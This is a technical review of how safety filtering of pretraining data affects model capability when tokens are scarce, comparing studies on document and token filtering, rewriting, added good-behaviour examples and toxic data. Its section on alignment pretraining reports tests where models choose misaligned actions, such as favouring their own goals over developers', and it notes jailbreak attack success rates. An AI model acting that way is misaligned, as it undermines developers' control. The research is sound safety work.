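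The results make a large loss of general capability unlikely at this scale. HellaSwag scores stayed within half a point of the unfiltered model's for every filter, and no filter lowered PIQA by more than 0.7 points. But a small loss would be easy to miss and might still matter. Chudnovsky and colleagues found that an increase of a few per cent in validation loss could be equivalent to wasting a third of the compute. Even the 1.7 points lost on MMLU are almost 9% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing.

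The evidence also comes from a single model size. Since larger models did best with looser quality filters, a safety filter that doesn't harm a 6.9-billion-parameter model could still harm a larger one. The models were also weak for their size, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. It reached 52.8%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with much longer training, scored 72.4%, so the unfiltered model had less biology knowledge to lose through filtering. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the filters might affect behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks don't cover, and they leave the effect of scale to future work.

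The result does not necessarily apply to filters for bad behaviour either. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another group had trained on text without toxic and harmful pages. Retraining this model to comply with harmful requests was only slightly harder than retraining an unfiltered one, and examples of compliance in the prompt misled it more easily. The researchers suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity.

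### Barely more than one epoch

The filtered models had to train on some of their text twice to reach 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as slightly more than one epoch. If the removed documents were of average length, the strong filter left about 458 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens, so R was about 1.09.

Repeating 42 billion tokens is too little repetition to matter. Chai and Xiong's rule gives an excess loss of about 0.00002 bits per byte for a model of this size. The lowest value they measured for a repeated token in a second epoch was 0.87 of a fresh one. Even at that value, replacing 42 billion fresh tokens with repeats would be like losing about 5 billion tokens, or 1% of the run. None of the four benchmarks could detect a loss that small.

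The 8.42% is a share of documents, and the share of tokens could be higher or lower. Long documents have more chances to contain two of the listed terms, which would make the share of tokens higher. But most of the documents removed in the final phase were scientific papers, which average only about 370 tokens in that mix, compared with 1,220 for the web pages. The uncertainty makes little difference, because even if the flagged pretraining documents were three times as long as the others, R would rise to 1.28 and the predicted excess loss would still be below 0.0001 bits per byte. Hidden copies are less of a concern than in the original DCLM-Baseline because the corpus was deduplicated.

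The experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing flagged biology with a second pass over other pages. "No observed degradation" is not evidence about the effect of a sixth or seventh pass, which a run short of text might need.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons-related text

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They don't give the share of text removed, and they describe the models' size only as "medium".

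They first tested several ways of finding harmful documents on examples written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to flag harmful text, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines how many of the harmful documents a classifier finds with how often its flags are right). Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model trained for the task, which scored 0.94.

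Chen and colleagues also tried the small classifier followed by a prompted one. Models trained on text filtered this way did slightly better on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered text, so the second step made the filter useless. They suggest that the synthetic examples differed too much from real web pages. High accuracy on test documents does not guarantee that a filter will remove the right text.

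Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on hazardous WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 42% of the margin over chance on multiple-choice questions, though the two studies used different questions and models.

At one of the several filter thresholds they tried, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on MMLU, its chemistry and biology questions, code, prose, or mathematics. Stricter thresholds mainly lowered chemistry and biology scores, as one would expect when a filter starts to remove ordinary science. The mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

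Repetition could not affect this comparison either, because Chen and colleagues drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered set. This isolates the effect of the content well, but it assumes that the developer has spare text.

### What developers disclose about their own filters

Neither study gives the share of text that a safety filter removes from the training data of a leading commercial model. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data. None of these companies gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

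In a typical statement, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, from the pretraining data for its 2025 open-weight model. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep details of their filtering private for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

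*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, an Anthropic article about later research, again doesn't give the share of training data removed. It calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer who wants one model with advanced virology and another without it has to train both. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

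These accounts contain no figures for a production filter. Outsiders estimating how much data such a filter removes have to use the share removed in *Deep Ignorance*, where the strictest version removes nine times as much as the most selective one.

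## Safety methods that discard less text

The strongest *Deep Ignorance* filter probably removed mostly harmless documents, and even a harmful page usually contains some ordinary text that a model could learn from. A developer short of text could keep more of it by removing only the dangerous words, rewriting harmful pages, or leaving them in and adding examples of good behaviour.

### Removing words instead of documents

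In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to stop language models from learning medicine while leaving their knowledge of biology and other subjects intact. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge because models small enough for the experiment have few dangerous abilities to remove. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens of FineWeb-Edu per parameter.

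A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page. One page in Rathi and Radford's labelled data is about hydroponic farming and mentions E. coli and salmonella in a single sentence. Discarding the page loses the text about farming, and keeping it lets the medical phrase through. A token filter can remove only the phrase. Models can learn from short phrases that accumulate across documents. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 picked up some French from the few French phrases in its English training documents.

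Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling pages. The researchers began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. One Claude model described every feature, another picked out the medical ones, and 600 of those passed a quality check. The researchers labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. They then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

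Running the autoencoder over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used its labels to train a classifier with 224 million parameters. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can refer to an infection or to software. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894, measured against the autoencoder's labels. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, which are easier to get, worked almost as well.

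Rathi and Radford then filtered the medical tokens in two ways. With masking, the model still reads a medical token as context for the words after it, but its error in predicting that token does not change the parameters. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Masking keeps the rest of the page coherent, but removal hides the subject more thoroughly. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took about four times as much retraining after removal as after masking.

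Each filter was set to drop between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and models of 521 million parameters were trained on the results. At any given loss on medical papers, the token filter gave a lower loss than the document filter on biology papers, which were meant to be kept. Dropping more tokens with the token filter still raised that loss. Part of the increase may come from shorter effective training, since a model that reads a fixed number of tokens with half of them masked learns to predict only half as many.

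The 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, whichever filter the researchers used. Filtering lowered scores on MMLU's medical questions, and token filtering lowered them more than document filtering. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores on the biology questions, but had no visible effect on subjects outside biology and medicine.

Rathi and Radford measured the slowdown from each filter by calculating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical text. For the largest model, document filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of about 30, and token removal slowed it by more than 7,000. Judging by their sizes, the unfiltered models span a factor of only about 900 in compute, so the second figure probably relies on extending their curve below the smallest model. Even with a large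 error, token removal would still slow learning far more than document filtering.

Both slowdowns grew with model size, so filtering removes medical knowledge more effectively from larger models. That does not mean it harms their learning of other subjects less. The researchers found that larger models can learn the other subjects fairly well from heavily filtered text, but a stricter threshold still raised the loss on those subjects.

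Rathi and Radford don't mention repeating any text, and they had no need to, because their largest model required about 36 billion tokens and FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion. Masking could be more useful in a run that is short of text than it was in their experiments. A masked token takes as much compute to process as any other, but this waste matters less when the limit is text rather than compute, and the developer keeps every harmless token on the page. Rathi and Radford also point out that precision is particularly important when data are limited.

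Precision depends on accurate labels, though. Randomly flipping even a small share of them made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold until it catches nearly all the dangerous tokens, but that discards more harmless text, which the method is meant to avoid.

Filtering may leave a model unable to recognise which requests to refuse, because it knows nothing about the dangerous subject. The researchers tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

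### Rewriting harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful pages while preserving the information in them. They scored pages from FineWeb-Edu from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), taking the higher of two classifiers' scores to miss as little unsafe text as possible. The scale covers much more than dangerous knowledge. A page scores 1 for mild profanity or a mention of alcohol, and 2 for casual medical or financial advice, so training only on pages that score 0 discards many harmless ones.

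Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages scored 1 to 3 in forms such as podcasts, textbook chapters and conversations, adding explanations of why the subject is sensitive. The researchers turned the worst pages, scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into short moral lessons.

The rewritten corpus has more than 100 billion tokens. One of the resulting models was trained on 600 billion tokens, according to its web page, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*. If the model read the rewritten corpus once, that corpus made up about a sixth of its training text. The share of the original text that the classifiers flagged could be quite different, because rewriting changes a page's length. In one example, a brief web entry about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a long conversation between a parent and a child. The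 opening of the conversation explains that lynching was wrong but names neither the town nor the year, so rewriting can lose facts even when it adds text.

The table shows results for models with 1.7 billion parameters. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. Maini and colleagues trained each model to refuse such requests, then fine-tuned it on ordinary mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals, and then measured the rate.

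| Training text | Attack success rate | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages that score 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% | |
| Moral lessons added as well | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Filtering alone made the model easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think a model that was never trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They also inserted a warning marker into unsafe passages during pretraining. During generation, the program drops continuations likely to lead to the marker. Combined with the rewriting, refusals and lessons, this lowered the attack success rate to about 8%.

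The average benchmark score rose by 0.7 points with rewriting alone and by 0.1 with the refusals and lessons included, so the alignment tax was negative in both cases. The researchers claim only that their methods don't reduce capability, and the scores don't support much more than that. Over half of the 0.7-point gain comes from Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. All the models score close to chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell by 2.2 points.

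A follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), reports a small gain in capability more directly. The researchers introduced the same methods at different points in training runs of 600 billion tokens. Models that had the rewritten text and refusals from the beginning averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for models trained only on safe pages. The researchers call early intervention mildly beneficial and attribute the benefit to the quality of the synthetic text.

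Most of that gain comes from TriviaQA, where the score rose from 6.0% to 12.7%. Without TriviaQA, the average gain falls from 1.1 points to 0.2. In the original study, adding rewritten text to the safe pages lowered the TriviaQA score, so the gain may not be reliable. Sam and colleagues also compare their models with one trained on safe pages, not with one trained on the unchanged corpus, so the gain is a reason to prefer rewriting to deleting but doesn't show a negative alignment tax.

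If the gain is real, it may have little to do with safety. Developers already rewrite harmless web pages, as in Nemotron-CC, because clean synthetic text can improve a model. Separating the effect of safer content from the effect of cleaner text would require a comparison with a model trained on rewritten harmless pages.

Neither study reports how often the models repeated their text. Repetition probably made little difference to the scores, because the models are small and were trained for a very long time, on about 350 tokens per parameter. Even if they had trained on all their text four times, Chai and Xiong's rule would predict an excess loss of only about 0.0005 bits per byte. For the same reason, the experiments can't show how much rewriting would help a large model that is short of unique tokens.

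Rewriting takes far more compute than filtering. Generating 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, not counting reading the original pages. That is about a quarter of the compute for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filter took under 1%. The proportion would be much smaller when training a large model, since rewriting a page takes the same compute whatever model later trains on it.

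The method is also a poor fit for dangerous biology. It prompts the rewriting model to keep as much knowledge as possible, but a laboratory protocol for a virus is dangerous because of the knowledge it contains. Rewriting suits text that is harmful because of its attitude or lack of context.

### Adding examples of good behaviour

Some text may be harmful because of how it portrays AI. The web has many stories and articles about machines that deceive people or seize power, and a model told that it is an AI assistant may act like the machines described in its training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared removing such text with adding documents about AI systems that behave well.

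Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM text, then on 50 billion more in a final phase. The filter used lists of terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of the text in the main phase and 7.88% in the final one. As an alternative to filtering, the researchers kept all the web text and added synthetic documents equal to about 1% of it, or 5.5 billion tokens. In each document, an AI system in a difficult situation chooses the responsible action, and the text explains why it rejected the other option.

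They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI system has to decide whether its successor will follow the developers' goals or its own. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the scenarios, and the synthetic documents covered situations like these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The first two columns of results show how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training, while the capability scores are from after it.

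| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents | Average of seven capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 49% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 48% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 45% |

Removing text lowered the first rate by 14 points, and adding documents with good examples lowered it by 36. The added documents worked about as well on questions they didn't cover, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. Doing both gave about the same result as adding documents alone, so for this purpose a developer could keep the 9% of the corpus that the filter would remove.

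Tice and colleagues argue that the filtered model's training data contained almost no examples of an AI system making a high-stakes decision, so the model had little to guide its choice. Their filter also removed most of the neutral and favourable discussion of AI. A more selective filter might do better, but it would still add no new examples of good behaviour.

The difference persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added documents. A developer could also add the documents late. Adding half a billion synthetic tokens in an extra phase at the end of pretraining resulted in a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout.

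Picking an action in a short multiple-choice question is much easier than behaving well in a long task, and we can't tell from these results whether the effect would carry over. The added documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data starts to behave badly in general.

A method that discards nothing can still reduce capability. Adding good examples throughout training lowered the benchmark average by about four points, and adding them late lowered it by about two, while the filter lowered it by about one. Most of the four-point loss comes from two tests, ARC-Easy (from 85% to 74%) and PIQA (from 66% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%). These drops are surprisingly large for a 1% addition. Tice and colleagues suggest that the order of the training data may have contributed, and that the DCLM corpus was so well tuned to some of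 these tests that any addition might lower the scores. They trained each version only once, so chance could also account for part of the loss.

Of the methods compared here, only this filter is known to have made the model repeat web text. The researchers replaced the flagged documents with random documents from the rest of the corpus, which left 453.5 billion unique tokens in a main phase of 500 billion, or about 1.1 epochs. That is as little repetition as in *Deep Ignorance*, and too little to explain a one-point drop. The synthetic documents were repetitive in a different way, since there were about 2,800 for each matching question and many of them might amount to partial repeats for a capable model.

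*Beyond Safe Data* describes another way to add safety text, by inserting short comments on the safety of the preceding passage into ordinary pages. Models with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way on FineWeb-Edu became better at recognising unsafe text. As with the synthetic documents, the original pages stay in the corpus, but the comments take up part of the token budget.

### Toxic text that makes correction easier

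Tice and colleagues also trained a model with added documents about AI systems that behave badly. Compared with the unfiltered model, it chose the misaligned action more often before post-training (51% of the time) but less often afterward. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that including some toxic text in pretraining made a model's toxicity easier to correct, which may explain this result.

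Li and colleagues trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text from C4, roughly 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training text. As the share rose, the models' own text generally became more toxic, but simple classifiers also detected toxicity more accurately from the models' internal activity. They think a model with few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing it damages other abilities. With more examples, the representation becomes more distinct.

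To test this, they used steering, which shifts some of the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better for all three measures.

| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
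|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

With weak steering, the model trained with 4chan data produced much less toxic text than the one trained only on clean data, at almost the same loss. The advantage is less consistent with stronger steering. In the last two rows, where the losses are similar, the 4chan model is far better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts.

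The benefit also appeared with methods other than steering. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts was 13.0 for the model pretrained with 10% toxic text and 29.7 for the one pretrained on clean text. Their losses were 2.73 and 2.71, respectively. Fine-tuning on good conversations also worked slightly better on the 4chan model.

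Steering worked best when 10% of the text was toxic, and larger shares made the steered models more toxic again. Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own best share by experiment, because the 10% figure comes from a small model, a short training run and a single, extreme source of toxic text. They also leave open whether the effect extends to other kinds of unwanted text.

The paper doesn't mention repetition, and C4 is large enough that the researchers didn't need to repeat the clean text. They added toxic text without removing anything, so the models given more toxic text also trained for longer. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when toxic pages replace clean ones within a fixed token budget.

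These results seem to conflict with the finding that removing medical tokens made it easier for a model to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that the tasks differ because a model can refuse medical questions just by telling a subject it has learned from one it hasn't. Toxic sentences are mostly made of words that also appear in harmless text, so a model needs examples of toxic use to recognise them. A developer could therefore remove text about dangerous biology, token by token if possible, and still have reason to keep some toxic pages, as long as later training corrects the behaviour they encourage.

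## Estimating the cost of a safety filter when tokens are scarce

*Deep Ignorance*, *Alignment Pretraining* and Anthropic's study tested safety filters with little or no repetition of data, so we have to estimate how much a filter would hurt a training run that is short of tokens. It helps to split this estimate into two parts.

A safety filter can make a model worse in two ways. First, it leaves fewer unique tokens, so training repeats the remaining pages more often. Deleting the same number of tokens at random would do the same harm. Second, it removes harmless knowledge along with the dangerous kind, and extra passes over other pages cannot restore that knowledge. However, losing the content of the deleted pages can improve the model if those pages were worse than average.

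### The volume cost

Suppose a safety filter removes a share f of the tokens and the developer keeps the same token budget. U falls to (1 − f)U, so the number of epochs rises from R to R/(1 − f). The rule that Chai and Xiong fitted to their repeated runs gives the excess loss before and after the cut, in bits per byte:

ΔL = 0.0203·z^1.07, with z = R(R − 1)/(D/N)

The volume cost is the difference between the two values. For a run of four epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, z is 0.6 and the excess loss is about 0.0118. A filter that removes 9% of the tokens, roughly the share of documents that the strong *Deep Ignorance* filter removed, raises R to 4.4 and the excess loss to 0.0148. The estimated volume cost is therefore 0.003. The same calculation gives these estimates for other runs:

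| Tokens per parameter | Epochs before the cut | Excess loss, nothing removed | 9% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0017 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.0118 | 0.0148 | 0.061 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.061 | 0.076 | 0.29 |
| 300 | 1 | 0 | under 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 300 | 4 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 0.0034 |
| 300 | 8 | 0.0034 | 0.0042 | 0.016 |

Removing 9% of the data does almost no harm in a single-epoch run. For a small cut, z rises by about f·R(2R − 1)/(D/N), and R(2R − 1) is 1 for one epoch, 28 for four and 120 for eight. A single-epoch test can therefore miss nearly all of the harm that the same filter would do by reducing the amount of data in a run with more epochs.

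We can convert the 0.003 increase in loss into compute to judge how large it is. In the single-epoch fit by Chai and Xiong, the loss approaches 0.583 bits per byte as the run grows. A model with a total loss of 1 bit per byte can therefore improve by at most 0.417, and with the best split between parameters and tokens, this remainder shrinks as C^−0.116, where C is compute. Adding 0.003 to the loss is equivalent to wasting about 6% of the compute. A much larger model has less room to improve, so the same increase would waste a larger share.

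In the trillion-parameter run on DCLM-Baseline, removing 9% of the corpus would raise R from 5.3 to 5.8 and add an estimated 0.006 to the loss. A more selective filter that removed just under 1% of the text, as the two-stage *Deep Ignorance* filter did in pretraining, would add about 0.0005.

These figures are rough, because the rule comes from models of only 23 to 361 million parameters trained for up to 16 epochs. Chai and Xiong also treat differences below 0.002 as unresolved, so the 0.003 is barely above the noise in their data.

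The estimates are probably too high for a run with weight decay, and the penalty also depends on the optimiser. In a comparison at 59 million parameters, the penalty for four epochs was 0.0115 with Muon, the optimiser used to derive the rule, and 0.0050 with the more common AdamW.

The penalty formula from Lovelace and colleagues provides a check, but only a partial one because they used ordinary weight decay and models of up to 1 billion parameters. In the four-epoch run at 20 tokens per parameter, a 9% cut raises their one-constant penalty by 0.0034 per token. If a token averages four bytes, that is about 0.0012 bits per byte, well under half the estimate from the other rule. With the stronger weight decay that reduced their penalty by 70%, the increase would be less than 0.0004 bits per byte. For the trillion-parameter run, the same formula with ordinary weight decay gives about 0.002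 instead of 0.006.

All these calculations assume that training repeats every part of the corpus equally often. When Chai and Xiong repeated only part of the training text and kept the rest fresh, their rule, scaled by the repeated share, overstated the penalty about fourfold. A developer who repeats a small filtered set within a larger mix would therefore probably see a smaller penalty from lost volume than the table gives.

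A developer can also replace the removed pages by loosening the quality filter slightly. If a safety filter removes 9% of a corpus made from the top 10% of pages, keeping the top 11% restores its size. In the original DCLM comparison, going from the top 10% to the top 15% lowered the benchmark average by 1.2 points, so going to 11% might lower it by about a quarter of a point. That comparison involved almost no repetition, however, and in a run with many epochs the extra pages could well help more than another pass over the best ones.

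### The content cost

The loss of useful content is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the filter deletes and whether the remaining pages cover the same material. Word lists are especially likely to delete useful text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains that the dataset's developers filtered adult material by web address, partly because the word list used for C4 had removed too much legal and medical text.

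Even accurate filtering can remove text a model needs. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on data heavily filtered for toxicity generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity. Repeating the filtered data would not supply the missing examples.

Average validation loss can hide this kind of harm. Suppose biology makes up 2% of the held-out text and a filter raises the loss on it by 0.05. The average then rises by only 0.001, a third of the estimated increase from lost data volume in the four-epoch example, even though the model has become noticeably worse at biology.

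A filter can also create a shortage in one source while barely changing the size of the corpus. If a developer plans to train on a set of biology papers four times and a safety filter removes half of them, the developer has to train on the rest eight times to keep the papers' share of the mix. In the Tsinghua and ByteDance experiments, three or four passes worked best for medical text. The developer could instead give the papers a smaller share, but then the model would learn less biology.

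### How much the two kinds of filter overlap

A safety filter has no extra cost for a page that the quality filter would have deleted anyway. Let s be the share of the whole pool that the safety filter flags, q the share of the pool that the quality filter keeps, and k the share of the flagged text that the quality filter keeps. After quality filtering, the safety filter removes a share

f = s·k/q

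If the filters are unrelated, k equals q and f equals s. If the quality filter tends to delete the pages the safety filter targets, k is smaller than q and the safety filter has less left to remove.

For example, suppose the safety filter flags 5% of the pool. If a strict quality filter keeps 10% of all text but only 2% of the flagged text, the safety filter would then remove 1% of the remaining text. If a looser quality filter keeps 50% of all text and 40% of the flagged text, the safety filter would remove 4%. In this case, the safety filter's own effect on the token supply would become noticeable only as the developer loosened the quality filter.

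The available data mostly suggest that quality filtering raises the share of harmful text, which leaves a safety filter with a larger share to remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested two quality classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl that mention named people. They counted a sentence as harmful if one of several word lists or toxicity classifiers flagged it. A quality classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia articles kept 85% of all the sentences but 90.5% of the harmful ones (the paper's text gives 93.5%). Another, trained on pages linked from Reddit, kept 55% of all the sentences and 69.3% of the harmful ones. A safety filter run after that second classifier would have to remove a share of the sentences about 1.26 times as large as it would without the classifier.

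These labels are crude, though. One of the five most frequent matches from a hate-speech list was "married to", so some of the sentences labeled harmful were surely harmless. Both quality classifiers also imitate the kind used for GPT-3, and a stricter modern classifier may behave differently.

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, distinguish toxic pages from harmless pages about sensitive subjects, such as news reports on violence or advice on recovering from an eating disorder. They used GPT-4o to label a million pages from each of three corpora:

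| Corpus | Toxic pages | Harmless pages on sensitive subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

FineWeb has nearly the same share of toxic pages as the raw crawl, but three times the share of harmless pages that an imprecise filter might delete. Mendu and colleagues point out that quality filters remove many shopping sites, which leaves a higher proportion of news, health and law.

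On FineWeb, a filter that removed only the toxic pages would have an estimated volume cost of 0.0012 in the four-epoch run at 20 tokens per parameter. A filter that also removed every harmless page on a sensitive subject would delete up to 14.5% of the corpus and have a volume cost of about 0.0055, if the pages were of average length. Its content cost would also be much higher.

The overlap also depends on the kind of harm. Toxic sexual pages fall from 2.2% of Common Crawl to 0.9% of FineWeb, so a filter for them would remove more from a less strictly filtered corpus. Toxic pages about self-harm, which include advice on extreme dieting, rise from 0.9% to 1.6%.

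None of these studies measured the overlap for dangerous biology, but a strict quality filter probably makes such text more common in the data it keeps. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus by topic and format and found that both the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers increase the share of pages on health and on science and technology. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scores science among the highest of 26 subject areas.

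A looser quality filter might therefore make the tokens lost to a biology filter matter less. The corpus would be larger, so the model would repeat it less, and the biology filter would remove a smaller share of it. How much smaller is unknown, because O'Brien and colleagues measured their removal rates on text that had already passed the DCLM quality filter.

Developers' reports on their own filters are of limited help. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus, reports generally low correlations between what its quality, toxicity and deduplication filters flag, which suggests that the toxicity filter removes mostly pages the others would keep. In *WanJuan-CC* (2024), safety filtering removed 14.3% of the deduplicated data, and quality filtering then removed about half of the rest. Running the quality filter first could give quite a different figure for safety, so a removal rate means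 little unless the order of the steps is known.

### Safety filters that improve quality

Some toxic pages are also spam or badly written, and removing them may improve a small model for reasons unrelated to safety. A developer who sees higher benchmark scores might conclude that the safety filter has a negative alignment tax. But the advantage of quality filtering tends to shrink as compute grows, and in experiments by Mohri and colleagues it eventually disappeared. If this gain also shrank or disappeared, while the harm from removing tokens grew as the remaining data was repeated more, a filter that helped in a small test could reduce capability in the full run.

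A filter can also change scores by changing the mix of topics and formats in the data. To measure this effect for quality filters, Wettig and colleagues copied the proportions of topics and formats that each filter produced, but picked documents at random within each category. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens. The copied proportions alone gave 84% of the average benchmark gain from FineWeb-Edu filtering, but only 35% of the gain from the DCLM classifier. Most of the DCLM gain therefore came from choosing better pages within each category.

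A biology filter might lower scores in the same way. The mix that Wettig and colleagues found best for MMLU contained much more science and technology than the original corpus, and more history and health. Removing biology and medicine shifts the corpus in the opposite direction. If that shift causes part of a drop on MMLU, the developer could recover some of the loss by sampling more of the harmless science pages, but would have to repeat those pages more often.

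### Testing a safety filter at small scale

A small test can measure these effects separately if it includes the right controls. The most important control is random removal, in which the developer deletes random documents until the corpus has lost as many tokens as the safety filter would remove, then trains for the same total number of tokens. Matching the number of documents is not enough, because flagged documents may be much longer or shorter than average.

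A second control deletes random documents with the same mix of topics and formats as those the safety filter removes. All the models should have the same size, token budget and training recipe.

| Training set | Compare it with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | No safety filter | Volume cost |
| Random removal with matched topics and formats | Random removal | Effect of the changed mix |
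| Safety filter | Random removal with matched topics and formats | Effect of removing those particular pages |

The content cost is the sum of the last two differences. *Deep Ignorance* had no random-removal control, but one was hardly necessary because training ran for about 1.1 epochs.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* offers some precedent for using a different kind of removal as a control. It includes an "inverse" filter, which deletes the least toxic text. This can show whether the direction of filtering matters, but it also changes the content of the data, so it can't isolate the effect of losing tokens.

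The test also has to repeat its text as often as the full run will. The developer can scale down the data, as Zhou and colleagues do, and shrink the model by the same factor so that z matches too.

For the trillion-parameter example, a test model could have 1 billion parameters, 20 billion training tokens and 3.8 billion unique tokens. A 9% cut would leave about 3.46 billion unique tokens and raise R from 5.3 to 5.8, as in the full run. The developer should remove duplicates before sampling, or hidden copies will make the full run more repetitive than the test.

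Detecting a difference of a few thousandths of a bit per byte requires several runs of each version. Chai and Xiong measured the excess loss for one two-epoch set-up with three random seeds, and the results ranged from 0.0003 to 0.003. They got much more precise results when the runs they compared had the same starting parameters and data order. With six such pairs, they measured a difference of 0.0039 (95% interval 0.0033 to 0.0045).

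Training all four versions six times would take about 2.9 × 10^21 operations, or 0.002% of the compute for the full run. The developer could also delete half the corpus at random, which would make the effect of having less data easier to measure. The rule gives an increase of about 0.09 for that cut, about 16 times the increase for a 9% cut. A few cuts of different sizes would show whether the rule holds for the developer's own recipe.

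General validation loss is suitable for measuring the effect of having less data. To measure the effect of losing the filtered content, the developer should also measure loss separately on harmless text close to the filtered subject, such as ordinary biology and medical papers. Small models do too poorly on difficult biology questions for their scores to be informative, but their loss on these papers can still show whether they are learning the subject more slowly.

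Finally, the developer should repeat the test with models of several sizes, keeping R and D/N constant. If the safety filter's lead over random removal shrinks as the models grow, that lead was probably a gain in quality that the full run would not keep. A growing loss on harmless biology would suggest that the effect of the missing content also increases with scale, which a test on a single small model could not show.
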